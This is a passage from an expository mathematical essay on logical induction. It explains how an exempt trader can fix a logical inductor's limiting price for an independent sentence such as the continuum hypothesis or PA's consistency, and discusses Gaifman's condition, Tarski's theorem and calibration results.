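Vice joins the fund at full weight and without a budget, and the rest of the fund stays the same. The whole fund still gains less than $1 in any world, and the other traders' copies can still lose at most $2 in total, so Vice can never be more than $3 ahead. Let L be this upper limit.

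A limit on Vice's gains also limits its losses, even though nobody gave it a budget. Suppose Vice is down x dollars in the worlds where φ is true. Its average worth is not negative, so 0.9x is at most 0.1 times its gain in the other worlds. That gain is at most L, so x is at most L/9. If Vice is instead down y dollars in the worlds where φ is false, then 0.1y is at most 0.9L, so y is at most 9L. With L = 3, Vice can lose at most 33 cents if φ is true and $27 if φ is false.

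The proof that the market is still unexploitable depends on these limits. Without them, other traders could make unlimited gains at Vice's expense while the fund's total stayed below $1. Suppose the copy of trader k with budget b, whose weight is 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, gains V dollars in some world. The other copies lose at most $2 and Vice at most $27, so the fund gains at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇV − 29 dollars. The fund's gain must be less than $1, so V is less than 30 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. That is ten times the limit in the standard market but still finite, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

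The price must also converge to the target of 90 cents. If it converged to 80 cents instead, Vice would buy about a tenth of a share every day, and its worth in the worlds where φ is true would grow by about 2 cents a day. That worth would eventually pass $3, which is impossible. A limiting price above 90 cents leads to the same contradiction in the worlds where φ is false.

Vice's average worth is the sum of the squared gaps between the price and the target over all days so far, and it can't exceed 3. The price can therefore be 10 cents or more away from the target on at most 300 days, and a cent or more away on at most 30,000. These days needn't all come at the start, so the bound doesn't determine when the last of them will be.

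When there are more cells, Vice follows the same rule in each. In a cell with target weight a, it can lose at most L(1 − a)/a. If a is the smallest target weight, every other trader's gain stays below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ/a. Extreme targets therefore make the guarantee looser. At a target of 99 cents for φ, the smallest weight is 0.01 and the limit is 300 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. A target of $1 would give the other cell a weight of zero, so there would be no guarantee.

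### Why the other traders can't stop it

The list contains every polynomial-time trader, so it already includes one just like Vice but with a target of 10 cents, and one for every other target. They can't all succeed, and they fail because they have budgets.

As before, a trader with a budget of $1 can sell only ten shares of φ at 90 cents. All the other copies together can lose only $2, so if they trade only φ at that price, they can sell at most 20 shares, counted by their weights in the fund. No theorem rules out the worlds in which they have lost their money, so they can't get it back by waiting. Vice can buy and hold everything they sell.

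Vice would also fail if it were an ordinary member of the list. Its copy with a budget of $1 would have a weight of at most ¼, and the limit on its gains would be at least $12. The argument above would then allow for a loss of $108 in the worlds where φ is false, far more than its $1 budget. A larger budget doesn't help, because the weight halves with every extra dollar. Vice controls the price only because the builder exempts it from the rules for the rest of the list.

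The exemption is harmless because Vice trades only in φ, a sentence that nobody will ever settle. If Vice tried to hold "1 + 1 = 2" at 10 cents, other traders would buy shares from it every day, and they would earn money in every plausible world from the day the theorem appeared. They would exploit the market, but Vice's losses would keep the fund's total low.

### Two markets that disagree forever

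The construction works just as well with a target of 10 cents. Vice's maximum losses are then reversed: $27 if φ is true and 33 cents if φ is false. The limit on the other traders' gains is the same. This gives two unexploitable universal inductors, one whose price for φ converges to 90 cents and one whose price converges to 10 cents.

As far as the proof's author knew, these were the first logical inductors for which anyone could name the limiting price of a particular independent sentence. A computer could in principle run other logical inductors for any number of days, but their prices on any given day don't show where they will settle.

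Suppose someone could trade in both markets. Once the prices have almost settled, she could buy a share of φ for 10 cents in one market and sell it for 90 cents in the other. She would make 80 cents whether φ is true or false, and she could repeat the trade every day.

| | φ is true | φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Market that bought φ at 90 cents | +10 cents | −90 cents |
| Market that sold φ at 10 cents | −90 cents | +10 cents |
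| Both markets together | −80 cents | −80 cents |

Neither market is exploitable by itself, but the pair is open to a Dutch book. If φ has a truth value, one of the markets loses heavily, though no theorem will ever show which. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule this out, because it covers only traders who deal with one market at a time. A trader with enough time may simulate the other market and learn that an equally unexploitable reasoner would price φ at 10 cents, but that doesn't help it exploit the market that charges 90.

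The disagreement about φ also affects the prices of other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem $1, so any sentence that φ implies must have a limiting price of at least 90 cents in the first market, and any sentence that implies φ must have a limiting price of at most 10 cents in the second.

### From bit strings to PA and ZFC

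The original proof is about bits that no axioms constrain, which are very different from a sentence like the continuum hypothesis. According to a remark accompanying the proof, the results extend to logical inductors for any theory by conditioning, and the argument would also work for them directly with few changes. Only the direct argument gives the builder an exact price.

Suppose Vice holds φ at 90% in a universal inductor, and the builder then conditions on the axioms of PA. Suppose also that the inductor's limiting probability that all the axioms hold is 1% among strings that make φ true and 9% among strings that make it false. The first group then keeps 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the original probability, and the second keeps 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The two groups are now equally likely, so the price of φ has dropped from 90 cents to 50.

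If there were only one axiom α, the builder could allow for this in advance by giving "φ and α" a weight of 0.45, "not φ and α" a weight of 0.05, and "not α" the remaining 0.5. Conditioning on α would then give φ exactly 0.9. But PA and ZFC have infinitely many axioms, and Vice can control only finitely many cells.

The direct method avoids conditioning. The builder runs the standard algorithm with theorems of PA from the start and adds Vice to the fund, with a target for some sentence φ that is independent of PA. Most of the proof is unchanged. The main difference is that the other copies' losses are now limited to $2 only in worlds that are still plausible, so Vice's gains are limited to $3 only in those worlds. To derive limits on Vice's losses from this, the builder needs the $3 limit to hold whether φ is true or false. Because φ is independent of PA, it is true in some plausible worlds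 and false in others on every day. Vice's worth depends only on φ, so it has two possible values on any day, and both are below $3.

The algorithm doesn't check that φ is independent, so the builder has to be right about it. If PA actually refutes φ, then once the refutation appears, no plausible world makes φ true, and nothing limits what Vice's holdings would be worth in such a world. Vice keeps buying shares that are now worthless, its losses grow without limit, and other traders can exploit the market. Gödel and Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, assuming ZFC is consistent. One logical inductor for ZFC can therefore end up assigning the hypothesis a probability of 90%, and another 10%.

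The same method can fix the prices of several sentences if the builder drops the combinations of truth values that the theory rules out and gives each of the others a positive weight. An excluded combination may remain plausible until the deductive process has released enough theorems to rule it out. Vice makes only finitely many trades before then, each of limited size, so the total loss from them is limited.

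### How far the freedom goes

The builder can fix any finite number of prices, but the theorem doesn't extend to fixing infinitely many at once. Similarly, a finite set can match the set of primes on every number up to a million, but no finite set matches it on all numbers.

Strong convergence is stricter than weak convergence because it also compares the probabilities of sets that depend on infinitely many bits, such as the set containing only one particular infinite string. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability over all sets, is stricter still. The limits of universal inductors are not dense under either strong convergence or total variation distance.

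The counterexample is a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single string that no computer can produce, even if it may guess each bit and revise the guess finitely many times. One such string lists the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic in order. Suppose some universal inductor gave the string a positive limiting probability. Then, among all strings that share a long enough finite beginning with it, this one would have more than half of the probability. We could find any bit of the string by checking whether a 1 or a 0 in that position had more than half of the probability within that group. The inductor's daily prices would provide guesses that eventually settled on the right answer, which contradicts the choice of string. Every universal inductor must therefore give the string a limiting probability of 0, so none comes close to the distribution that gives it 1.

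An inductor can put a high price on any finite list of arithmetical truths that its builder knows, but it can't give positive probability to the complete list of arithmetical truths.

Another restriction is that most real numbers between 0 and 1 are not the limiting price of φ in any logical inductor. A program computes each logical inductor, and programs are finite texts, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. By Cantor's theorem, one cannot number all the real numbers between 0 and 1 this way. This hardly restricts anyone in practice, because every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 is the limiting price of φ in some logical inductor, and there are fractions as close as one likes to every possible price.

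Garrabrant and colleagues also prove what they call Occam bounds, which keep the limiting price of an independent sentence some distance from 0 and 1. The guaranteed distance is larger for sentences that a short program can write out. They don't rule out any fraction either, because they include a constant that can differ between inductors. In 2016, it was an open question whether the limits of any two universal inductors stay within some fixed factor of each other across all finite beginnings of strings.

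### Why averaging two markets can fail

The average of two unexploitable markets can be exploitable, even though the average of two coherent sets of prices is coherent. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a forum post that answers a question from the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, gives an example. So averaging the 90-cent and 10-cent markets would give a price that converges to 50 cents, but the resulting market might be exploitable.

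It uses self-referential sentences like the earlier χ, one for each day. Let χₙ be "the first market's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The first market is an ordinary logical inductor, so its price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. The second market is built to resist traders with much more time, enough to calculate the first market's price and find out whether χₙ is true. Its prices for these sentences must approach $1 for the true ones and $0 for the false ones, because otherwise those traders would exploit it.

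The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents when χₙ is true and about 25 cents when it is false. A trader can exploit this average without calculating anything. It buys a share when the price is near 75 cents, sells one when the price is near 25 cents, and waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence before trading again. It makes about 25 cents on each trade.

An unexploitable market can still have a limiting price of 50 cents for φ, since the builder can give Vice that target. The problem with the average comes from other sentences, on which one market's prices are more accurate than the other's and averaging loses some of that accuracy. People who pool their opinions on an unanswerable question by averaging all their credences face the same risk if some of them predict answerable questions better than others.

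Eisenstat also asked whether the set of limiting prices is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two inductors' limits is also the limit of some inductor. A reply in the comments on *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that it is not, because two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many inductors. The reply does not establish whether every average with rational weights is the limit of some inductor.

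### Any price on any single day

Choosing a limiting price does not determine the price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, one can take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, and still have a logical inductor.

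The reason is easiest to see in markets that post only finitely many nonzero prices each day, as the standard algorithm does. Suppose a trader could exploit the altered market. A second trader could store the altered prices in a finite table, sit out the affected days, and then place the same orders in the original market as the first trader places in the altered one. Their net worths would differ only by the value of the first trader's trades on the affected days, which is bounded, so the second trader would exploit the original market.

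"Finitely many days" can mean a million or a trillion, so any finite record of prices, however foolish, is the beginning of some logical inductor. Changing those prices doesn't affect the limit, so a builder can combine the change with Vice. For example, there is a logical inductor for ZFC that prices the continuum hypothesis at 10 cents every day for a million days and then converges to 90 cents. Someone who watched only the first million days could not tell it apart from a market that stays near 10 cents forever.

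Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with Cromwell's rule, which warns against assigning probability 0 or 1 to anything that isn't logically settled. A logical inductor can break the rule on any given day by pricing a sentence at 1 without a proof. It can't do so forever, because its limiting price for an independent sentence is never 0 or 1.

### What fixes the price in the standard algorithm

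It is fair to object that Vice is an arbitrary prejudice that no sensible designer would add. But the standard algorithm also depends on arbitrary choices, which affect the prices of independent sentences even when nobody intends them to.

The order of the traders depends on how the designer chooses to write programs as text, and a trader's position determines its weight. With a budget of $1, the first trader on the list has a weight of ¼, and the twentieth has a weight of about one in two million. If the first trader tends to buy φ and the twentieth tends to sell it, the buyer has over 500,000 times as much influence per share. Another programming language might reverse their positions. When a sentence is decidable, the theorem that settles it eventually makes up for a bad start, but no theorem ever settles φ.

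The budgets and weights are also choices. Garrabrant and colleagues use 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ because the sum of all possible losses then has a convenient limit, but many other weights would also keep the sum finite. They note that the algorithm's running time depends heavily on how one lists the traders and the fractions.

The fractions matter because the algorithm takes the first acceptable list of prices it finds. More than one list may qualify, especially in the early days, when the fund's permitted gain is as high as 50 or 25 cents. Searching in a different sequence can therefore produce different prices, which change the traders' later orders.

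The order of the theorems can also affect the price of φ, even if none of them settles it. Suppose a trader has spent all but a cent of its $1 budget on a sentence that PA will eventually prove. Until the proof appears, the trader has only a cent left in some plausible worlds, and the algorithm would shut it out for good if it lost that too. It can therefore bet almost nothing on φ. Once the proof rules out those worlds, it can bet far more. If the proof comes on day 100 in one market and on day 10,000 in another, the trader can influence φ's price much earlier in the first. The two markets may then end up with different prices for φ, although they eventually receive the same theorems.

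The limit on the traders' computing time is another choice in the definition. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, another forum post, calls the use of polynomial time "rather arbitrary". The post's main theorem implies that unexploitable markets can still disagree about φ when the traders have more computing time. If we keep only the prices of any ordinary logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth of these days is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then these prices, together with the theorems released by the same days, form a market that even traders with exponential time can't exploit.

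Skipping days doesn't change where a price converges, so every limiting price possible with polynomial-time traders is also possible with exponential-time ones, including both 10 cents and 90 cents for the continuum hypothesis.

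## Arithmetical truths the market need not find

An unexploitable market's price for "PA is consistent" can settle at 1 cent, even though the market correctly prices every bounded search for a contradiction. This sentence has a truth value, and nearly all mathematicians are confident that it is true. The continuum hypothesis may have no truth value, so a price of 10 cents for it may not be a mistake.

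### Bounded and unbounded consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two claims about PA. The bounded claim is that, for a particular number N, no PA proof of 0 = 1 has N or fewer symbols. The unbounded claim is that this holds for every N, which is what "PA is consistent" means.

A logical inductor over PA does very well on bounded claims. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, the price it assigns on day n to the bounded claim with N = f(n) approaches $1 as n grows. This holds even when f grows extremely fast, like the Ackermann function, whose value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.

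If PA is consistent, it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. The proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. Suppose the market priced these claims below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to release the theorem, and then start again. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk, and it would make at least 10 cents each time. It could also place its orders quickly, because each sentence contains only a description of f and the number n, so the trader never has to calculate f(n).

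The same argument works for any other consistent theory. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA eventually prices "no ZFC proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" at nearly $1, although ZFC is much stronger than PA.

A crude rule that assumes every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would pass these tests too, but it would do badly on inconsistent theories whose shortest contradictions are very long. For any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the contradictions are too long to have been found by then.

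The unbounded claim is another matter. "PA is consistent" is independent of PA, so its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and $1, and a builder who adds Vice to the fund can choose any fraction in between. If the builder chooses 1 cent, the limiting prices include these:

| Sentence | Limiting price | True? |
|---|---|---|
| No PA proof of 0 = 1 has a million or fewer symbols | $1 | yes |
| No PA proof of 0 = 1 has Ack(10, 10) or fewer symbols | $1 | yes |
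| PA is consistent | 1 cent | yes |
| PA is inconsistent | 99 cents | no |
| PA is inconsistent, but every proof of 0 = 1 has more than Ack(10, 10) symbols | 99 cents | no |

These prices are coherent and no efficient trader can exploit them, but they put 99% on a falsehood about the ordinary numbers.

### Why the two beliefs do not clash

It is consistent to be 99% sure that a proof of 0 = 1 exists and also certain, for any given length, that no such proof is that short, because there are infinitely many possible lengths. For each ordinary number k, PA refutes "the shortest proof of 0 = 1 has k symbols", so the price of that sentence goes to 0. The laws of probability then require a price of 0 for "the shortest proof has at most a million symbols", and likewise for every other finite range. This reasoning doesn't extend to all lengths at once, because no single sentence of arithmetic can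 list infinitely many alternatives.

In Gaifman's distribution over models of PA, 1% of the probability belongs to models in which PA is consistent, such as the ordinary numbers. The other 99% belongs to non-standard models that contain an infinitely long "proof" of 0 = 1. Its length exceeds every ordinary number, including a million and Ack(10, 10). So the bounded claims, that no proof of 0 = 1 is shorter than a given ordinary number, hold in all these models, even though the unbounded claim that no proof exists has a probability of only 1%.

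Someone who considered only the ordinary numbers could make a Dutch book against these prices with infinitely many bets. She would buy a share in "PA is consistent" for 1 cent and, for every k, a share in "the shortest proof of 0 = 1 has k symbols" for 0 cents. Exactly one of these shares is worth $1 in the ordinary numbers, but they may all be worthless in a non-standard model where PA is inconsistent, and the logical induction criterion takes such worlds into account.

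The market can give "PA is inconsistent" a high price without undermining its other beliefs about arithmetic. PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof that PA is consistent. Conditioning a logical inductor on this axiom therefore produces another logical inductor, which still prices every theorem of PA at $1 in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor must allow for non-standard numbers if people are to condition it safely on any sentence consistent with its theory.

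These results assume, as before, that PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, which makes "PA is consistent" independent of PA. If PA were inconsistent, the deductive process would eventually release two theorems that contradict each other. No world would be plausible from then on, so a trader's possible net worths would come from only finitely many days, and every market would therefore pass the test.

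### Programs that never halt

A computer program can work through all PA proofs in order and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs for ever. The claim that this program halts is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", so the claim's limiting price in the 1-cent market is 99 cents.

This is one case of a general result. Let q be any program that never halts, and let f be any computable function. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "q halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. Running q for f(n) steps is a finite calculation, so PA can prove that q has not halted by then, and a trader could profit from any price that stayed high. But if PA can't prove that q never halts, "q halts" is independent of PA, and the builder can set its limiting price at 99 cents. The market's prices would then imply that q almost certainly halts, but not within f(n)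 steps for large n, however fast the computable function f grows.

The restriction to computable functions matters. Let B be the longest running time of any halting program no longer than q. B is finite because there are only finitely many such programs. PA proves that if q halts, it halts within B steps, because q would then be one of those programs. So "q halts within B steps" has the same limiting price as "q halts", 99 cents. If the digits of B replaced its description in the sentence, the price would go to 0. PA can't prove that the description and the digits refer to the same number, since it could then prove that q never halts.

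Logical inductors do well on programs whose behaviour PA can settle. If an efficient procedure lists programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n approaches $1, however long the programs take. If it lists programs that provably never halt, the price approaches 0. The builder has freedom only over programs that run for ever but that PA cannot prove do so.

### Gaifman's condition

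A natural remedy is to tie the price of a general statement to the prices of its instances. In 1964 Gaifman proposed a condition that does this. If P is the probability and ψ(n) is a claim about the number n, then

P(for every n, ψ(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves ψ(n) for each number n, so every finite conjunction on the right has probability 1. The limit is then 1, and so is the probability of "PA is consistent". The same reasoning gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", provided a computer can run the test on each number.

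In the 1-cent market, the left side of the equation is 0.01 and the right side is 1. Every other logical inductor over PA also violates Gaifman's condition, because its limiting price for "PA is consistent" is below $1. No market could therefore satisfy both Gaifman's condition and the logical induction criterion.

The condition is very plausible if every object has a name. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that it follows from the laws of probability when all the models considered contain the same objects and a list of names covers them all. In such models, "something satisfies ψ" is true exactly when the first object satisfies it, or the second, and so on. So as n grows, the probability that at least one of the first n objects satisfies ψ must rise to the probability that something does. People usually think of "all swans are white" in a similar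 way, as meaning that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. The extra elements of non-standard models have no such names.

The condition also matters for learning from examples. Suppose someone's initial credence that all ravens are black is 0.1. After she has seen n black ravens, the laws of probability make it

0.1 ÷ P(the first n ravens are black).

Gaifman's condition guarantees that the divisor falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so her credence rises towards 1. Without that condition, the divisor might fall only to 0.5, and her credence would then never exceed 0.2, however many black ravens she saw. In the 1-cent market, the finite conjunctions already have probability 1, so checking more proofs gives no reason to raise the price of "PA is consistent".

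In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) call a model separating if, roughly, the language has names for enough of its objects to tell any two different functions apart. They prove that a probability can learn every general hypothesis that holds in some separating model if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. They name the second requirement after Antoine Augustin Cournot.

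They also show that such a probability exists. They list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. Each sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its model. Gaifman's condition holds because no model with important but nameless objects gets any weight.

Hutter and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. They add an endless chain of extra numbers to the ordinary ones and consider a property that every number has except one of the extra ones. A reasoner who put all her credence on this structure would be certain that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number she could name, but her credence that every number has it would be 0.

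A stronger version of Cournot's requirement would give positive probability to every sentence that has a model, and this can conflict with Gaifman's condition. Logical inductors follow the stronger requirement in that any sentence PA doesn't refute has a positive limiting price, including "PA is inconsistent". Hutter and colleagues construct a probability that, when conditioned on PA's axioms, assigns 0 to that sentence.

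### The cost of Gaifman's condition

Gaifman's condition determines the probability of every sentence of arithmetic, including the one stating that PA is consistent. Logicians classify these sentences by how they use "for every" and "there is", starting from claims that a computer can check in a limited number of steps, such as "91 is prime".

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there is an x such that [checkable claim] | this program halts |
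| Π₁ | for every x, [checkable claim] | every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |
| Σ₂ | there is an x such that for every y, [checkable claim] | there is a largest pair of twin primes |
| Π₂ | for every x there is a y such that [checkable claim] | there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes |

The classification continues with Σ₃, Π₃ and so on. One counterexample refutes a false Π₁ sentence, and one example proves a true Σ₁ sentence. Neither is enough to settle a Π₂ sentence such as "there are infinitely many twin primes". Finding more twin primes doesn't prove it, and a long search without finding another doesn't refute it.

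Mercier and colleagues prove that a probability that gives PA's theorems the value 1 and satisfies Gaifman's condition must give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof is by induction on the classes. PA settles every checkable claim correctly, so those claims have the right probabilities. At each later step, the instances ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on of a sentence "there is an x such that ψ(x)" already have the right probabilities. If the sentence is true, some instance has probability 1, so the sentence does too. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does "at least one of the first n instances is true" for every n. Gaifman's condition then gives the sentence probability 0. A "for every" sentence is the negation of a "there is" sentence, so it also gets the right value.

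So the condition removes all the freedom that inexploitability leaves on arithmetic, but nobody can compute the resulting probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. If some formula True(x) did, one could construct a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not True", in the same way as the earlier sentence about its own price. Then λ would be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction.

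Mercier and colleagues apply this to probabilities. Suppose a formula of arithmetic defined the probabilities, in the sense that it gave a fraction g(φ, n) within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ) for every sentence φ and every n. The condition

|1 − g(φ, n)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n

would then pick out the sentences with probability 1. Those are exactly the true ones, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. Therefore no formula of arithmetic can define a probability that satisfies Gaifman's condition.

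This result is stronger than the claim that no computer can calculate such a probability. Arithmetic can describe any computable sequence of prices and the values they converge to, so no computable market can reach Gaifman's probabilities, even in the limit.

The same theorem explains why discarding the worlds that are false of the ordinary numbers can't repair the logical induction criterion. Only the correct assignment of truth values to the sentences of arithmetic would be left. If the price of a true sentence then converged to less than $1, a trader could buy a share every day, and the trader's profits would grow without limit in the only remaining world. Prices would therefore have to converge to the truth value of every sentence, which no computable market can achieve.

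According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this obstacle in 1982. They avoided it by calling a probability definable if a formula defines it on the simplest empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth observed swan is white". Those probabilities determine all the others when the arithmetic is taken as fixed. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic, since no formula then defines the probabilities of the arithmetical sentences. A smaller concession is to cover only sentences up to some fixed class, since arithmetic can define truth for each class separately. But computable probabilities would then cover only the checkable claims in the lowest class.

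### Coherence by proof alone

Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's condition and require only coherence relative to PA, which depends on what PA proves, not on what is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

A formula of arithmetic can define probabilities of this kind. One construction starts with PA and goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding each one unless it would cause a contradiction, in which case it adds the negation. The resulting theory is complete, meaning that it decides every sentence. Sentences in the theory get probability 1 and all others get 0. A computer can approximate this construction by adding sentences provisionally and revising its choices when a contradiction appears. It revises its choice for any given sentence only finitely often, but nobody can tell in general which revision is the last.

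Weighted averages of several such theories give probabilities between 0 and 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that runs randomly chosen programs, treats their output as lists of sentences, and adds a list to the theory if the two are consistent. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the theory.

Mercier and colleagues prove that nobody can do better than approximate coherent probabilities and revise the approximations. Suppose a computer could calculate some coherent probabilities to any desired accuracy. It could then go through the sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation, so that all its choices so far had a positive probability of being true together. At least one option always qualifies, and the computer could find it by calculating enough decimal places. The choices would form a complete,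 consistent theory containing PA that a computer could list, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

Estimates that only ever rise towards the right value wouldn't help. The estimates for a sentence's negation would rise too, and subtracting them from 1 would give upper limits on the sentence's own probability. These upper limits and the sentence's own estimates, which are lower limits, would close in on the right value, so the computer could calculate it after all.

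The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent, and a computer can approach them but can never determine how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice because there is no guarantee about any finite stage. That is a fair objection to the limiting prices, but it has less force against the daily prices, which the logical induction criterion also constrains. The price of "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as the days pass, usually long before the deductive process can check the claim. But these guarantees don't specify when they take effect, so Mercier and colleagues could still object that nobody knows when to start relying on them.

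### Asking only for the true Π₁ sentences

Perhaps Gaifman's condition is too strong, and it would be enough for the price of every true Π₁ sentence to converge to $1. This would cover the consistency of PA and every true claim that a particular program never halts. It looks achievable, because a reasoner could presume that every Π₁ sentence is true until a counterexample appears.

In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied reasoners whose beliefs are computable, meet some plausible coherence requirements and converge to certainty on true Π₁ sentences. According to their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), they showed that such reasoners must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

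A short argument using self-reference shows why. If the price of every true Π₁ sentence converges to $1, then the price of every false Π₂ sentence converges to $0. For example, if there were only finitely many twin primes, then "there are no twin primes above m" would be a true Π₁ sentence for some number m. Its price would converge to $1, so the price of "there are infinitely many twin primes", which it contradicts, would converge to $0.

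Now let G be the sentence "the price of G is below 1 cent on infinitely many days". This is a Π₂ sentence, because it means that for every day there is a later one on which the price is below 1 cent. If G were false, its price would converge to 0 and so be below 1 cent on infinitely many days, which would make G true. So G is true, and its price is below 1 cent on infinitely many days. Since the price converges, its limit is at most 1 cent. The same argument works for a thousandth of a cent or any other positive amount.

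The argument uses only a few of the laws of probability. A market whose limiting prices obey all of them relative to PA can't meet the Π₁ requirement. Suppose one did. Choosing sentences one by one as before, always with positive probability, would give a complete theory X that contains every true Π₁ sentence, because their negations have probability 0. A computer given only approximations to the limiting prices could still guess whether each sentence is in X, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer.

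Let D be the sentence "from some day on, the guess is always that D is not in X". Suppose the guesses about D settle on "not in X" from day 500. Then "from day 500 on, the guess is always that D is not in X" is a true Π₁ sentence, so it belongs to X. It implies D, so D also belongs to X and the guesses are wrong. If they settle on "in X" instead, X contains a true Π₁ sentence that contradicts D, so D is not in X and the guesses are wrong again. So no computable market can have coherent limiting prices that equal 1 for every true Π₁ sentence.

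Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's theorem against a later version of the proposal by Hutter and colleagues, published in 2013. Given PA's axioms, a probability distribution that satisfies Gaifman's condition assigns probability 1 to every true Π₁ and Π₂ sentence, so no computable procedure can approximate it. Hutter and colleagues sought and found distributions that can learn any general law from its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that a computer can produce and improve, so they had to accept that the price of a true general statement may stay low even though each instance's price converges to $1.

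A logical inductor avoids the problem that Sawin and Demski describe because it never becomes certain of an unprovable Π₁ sentence. But it still can't be right about everything. If its price for its own version of G converges to 30 cents, G is false and the price is too high; if the price converges to half a cent, G is true and the price is far too low.

A builder who is sure that PA is consistent can have the deductive process release that sentence as an extra axiom, and its price will then converge to $1. The resulting stronger theory, PA plus "PA is consistent", can't prove its own consistency either, and the price of that new claim is again up to the builder. No computable deductive process can release all the true Π₁ sentences and no false ones. If one did, anyone could find out whether a given program halts by running it alongside the process until either the program stopped or the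 process released the sentence "this program never halts". One of the two would always happen, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether programs halt.

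## What answered questions reveal about unanswered ones

People judge forecasters by their records. If it rains on about 80% of the days when a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, people trust her next forecast, and they may also trust her on questions that nobody will ever check. By this standard, even the market that prices "PA is consistent" at 1 cent looks trustworthy, because every logical inductor must eventually do very well on questions that can be settled by proof in its theory.

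### The record on decidable sentences

Suppose an efficient procedure writes down one decidable sentence a day, and on infinitely many days the market prices the new sentence between 79 and 81 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the proportion of theorems among the sentences priced in that range settles down, it settles between 79% and 81%. If the proportion never settles down, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again. They call this recurring calibration. Their exact version gives only partial weight to days when the price is near the edges of the range, so that the count depends continuously on prices.

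A forecaster can fake calibration. Suppose she prices 100 claims at 80 cents and only 70 of them are true. She can then price another 50 claims at 80 cents that she knows are true. That makes 120 true claims out of 150, which is 80%.

Recurring unbiasedness is a stronger theorem that rules out this trick as a permanent habit. It lets a critic give each day a weight from 0 to 1. The critic must compute the weights by an efficient rule that depends continuously on prices, and their sum must grow without limit. Let pᵢ be the price of day i's sentence on that day, and let tᵢ be 1 if the theory proves the sentence and 0 if it refutes it. The market's bias up to day n is

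(w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. A critic who could pick out the forecaster's 50 padded claims, giving them weight 1 and every other claim weight 0, would find a bias of −20 cents.

The bias may fail to converge even when the prices are sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each cluster is tied to a different, very distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But each completed cluster makes up at least 90% of the list so far, so at least 90% of the sentences are true after a true cluster and at most 10% after a false one. The average price stays at 50 cents while the proportion of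 truths swings between these extremes, so the two match only when the proportion crosses 50%.

A third theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, applies when the critic chooses days far enough apart that a computer can work out each answer before the market prices the next chosen sentence. On those days the bias does converge to 0, even for the clusters.

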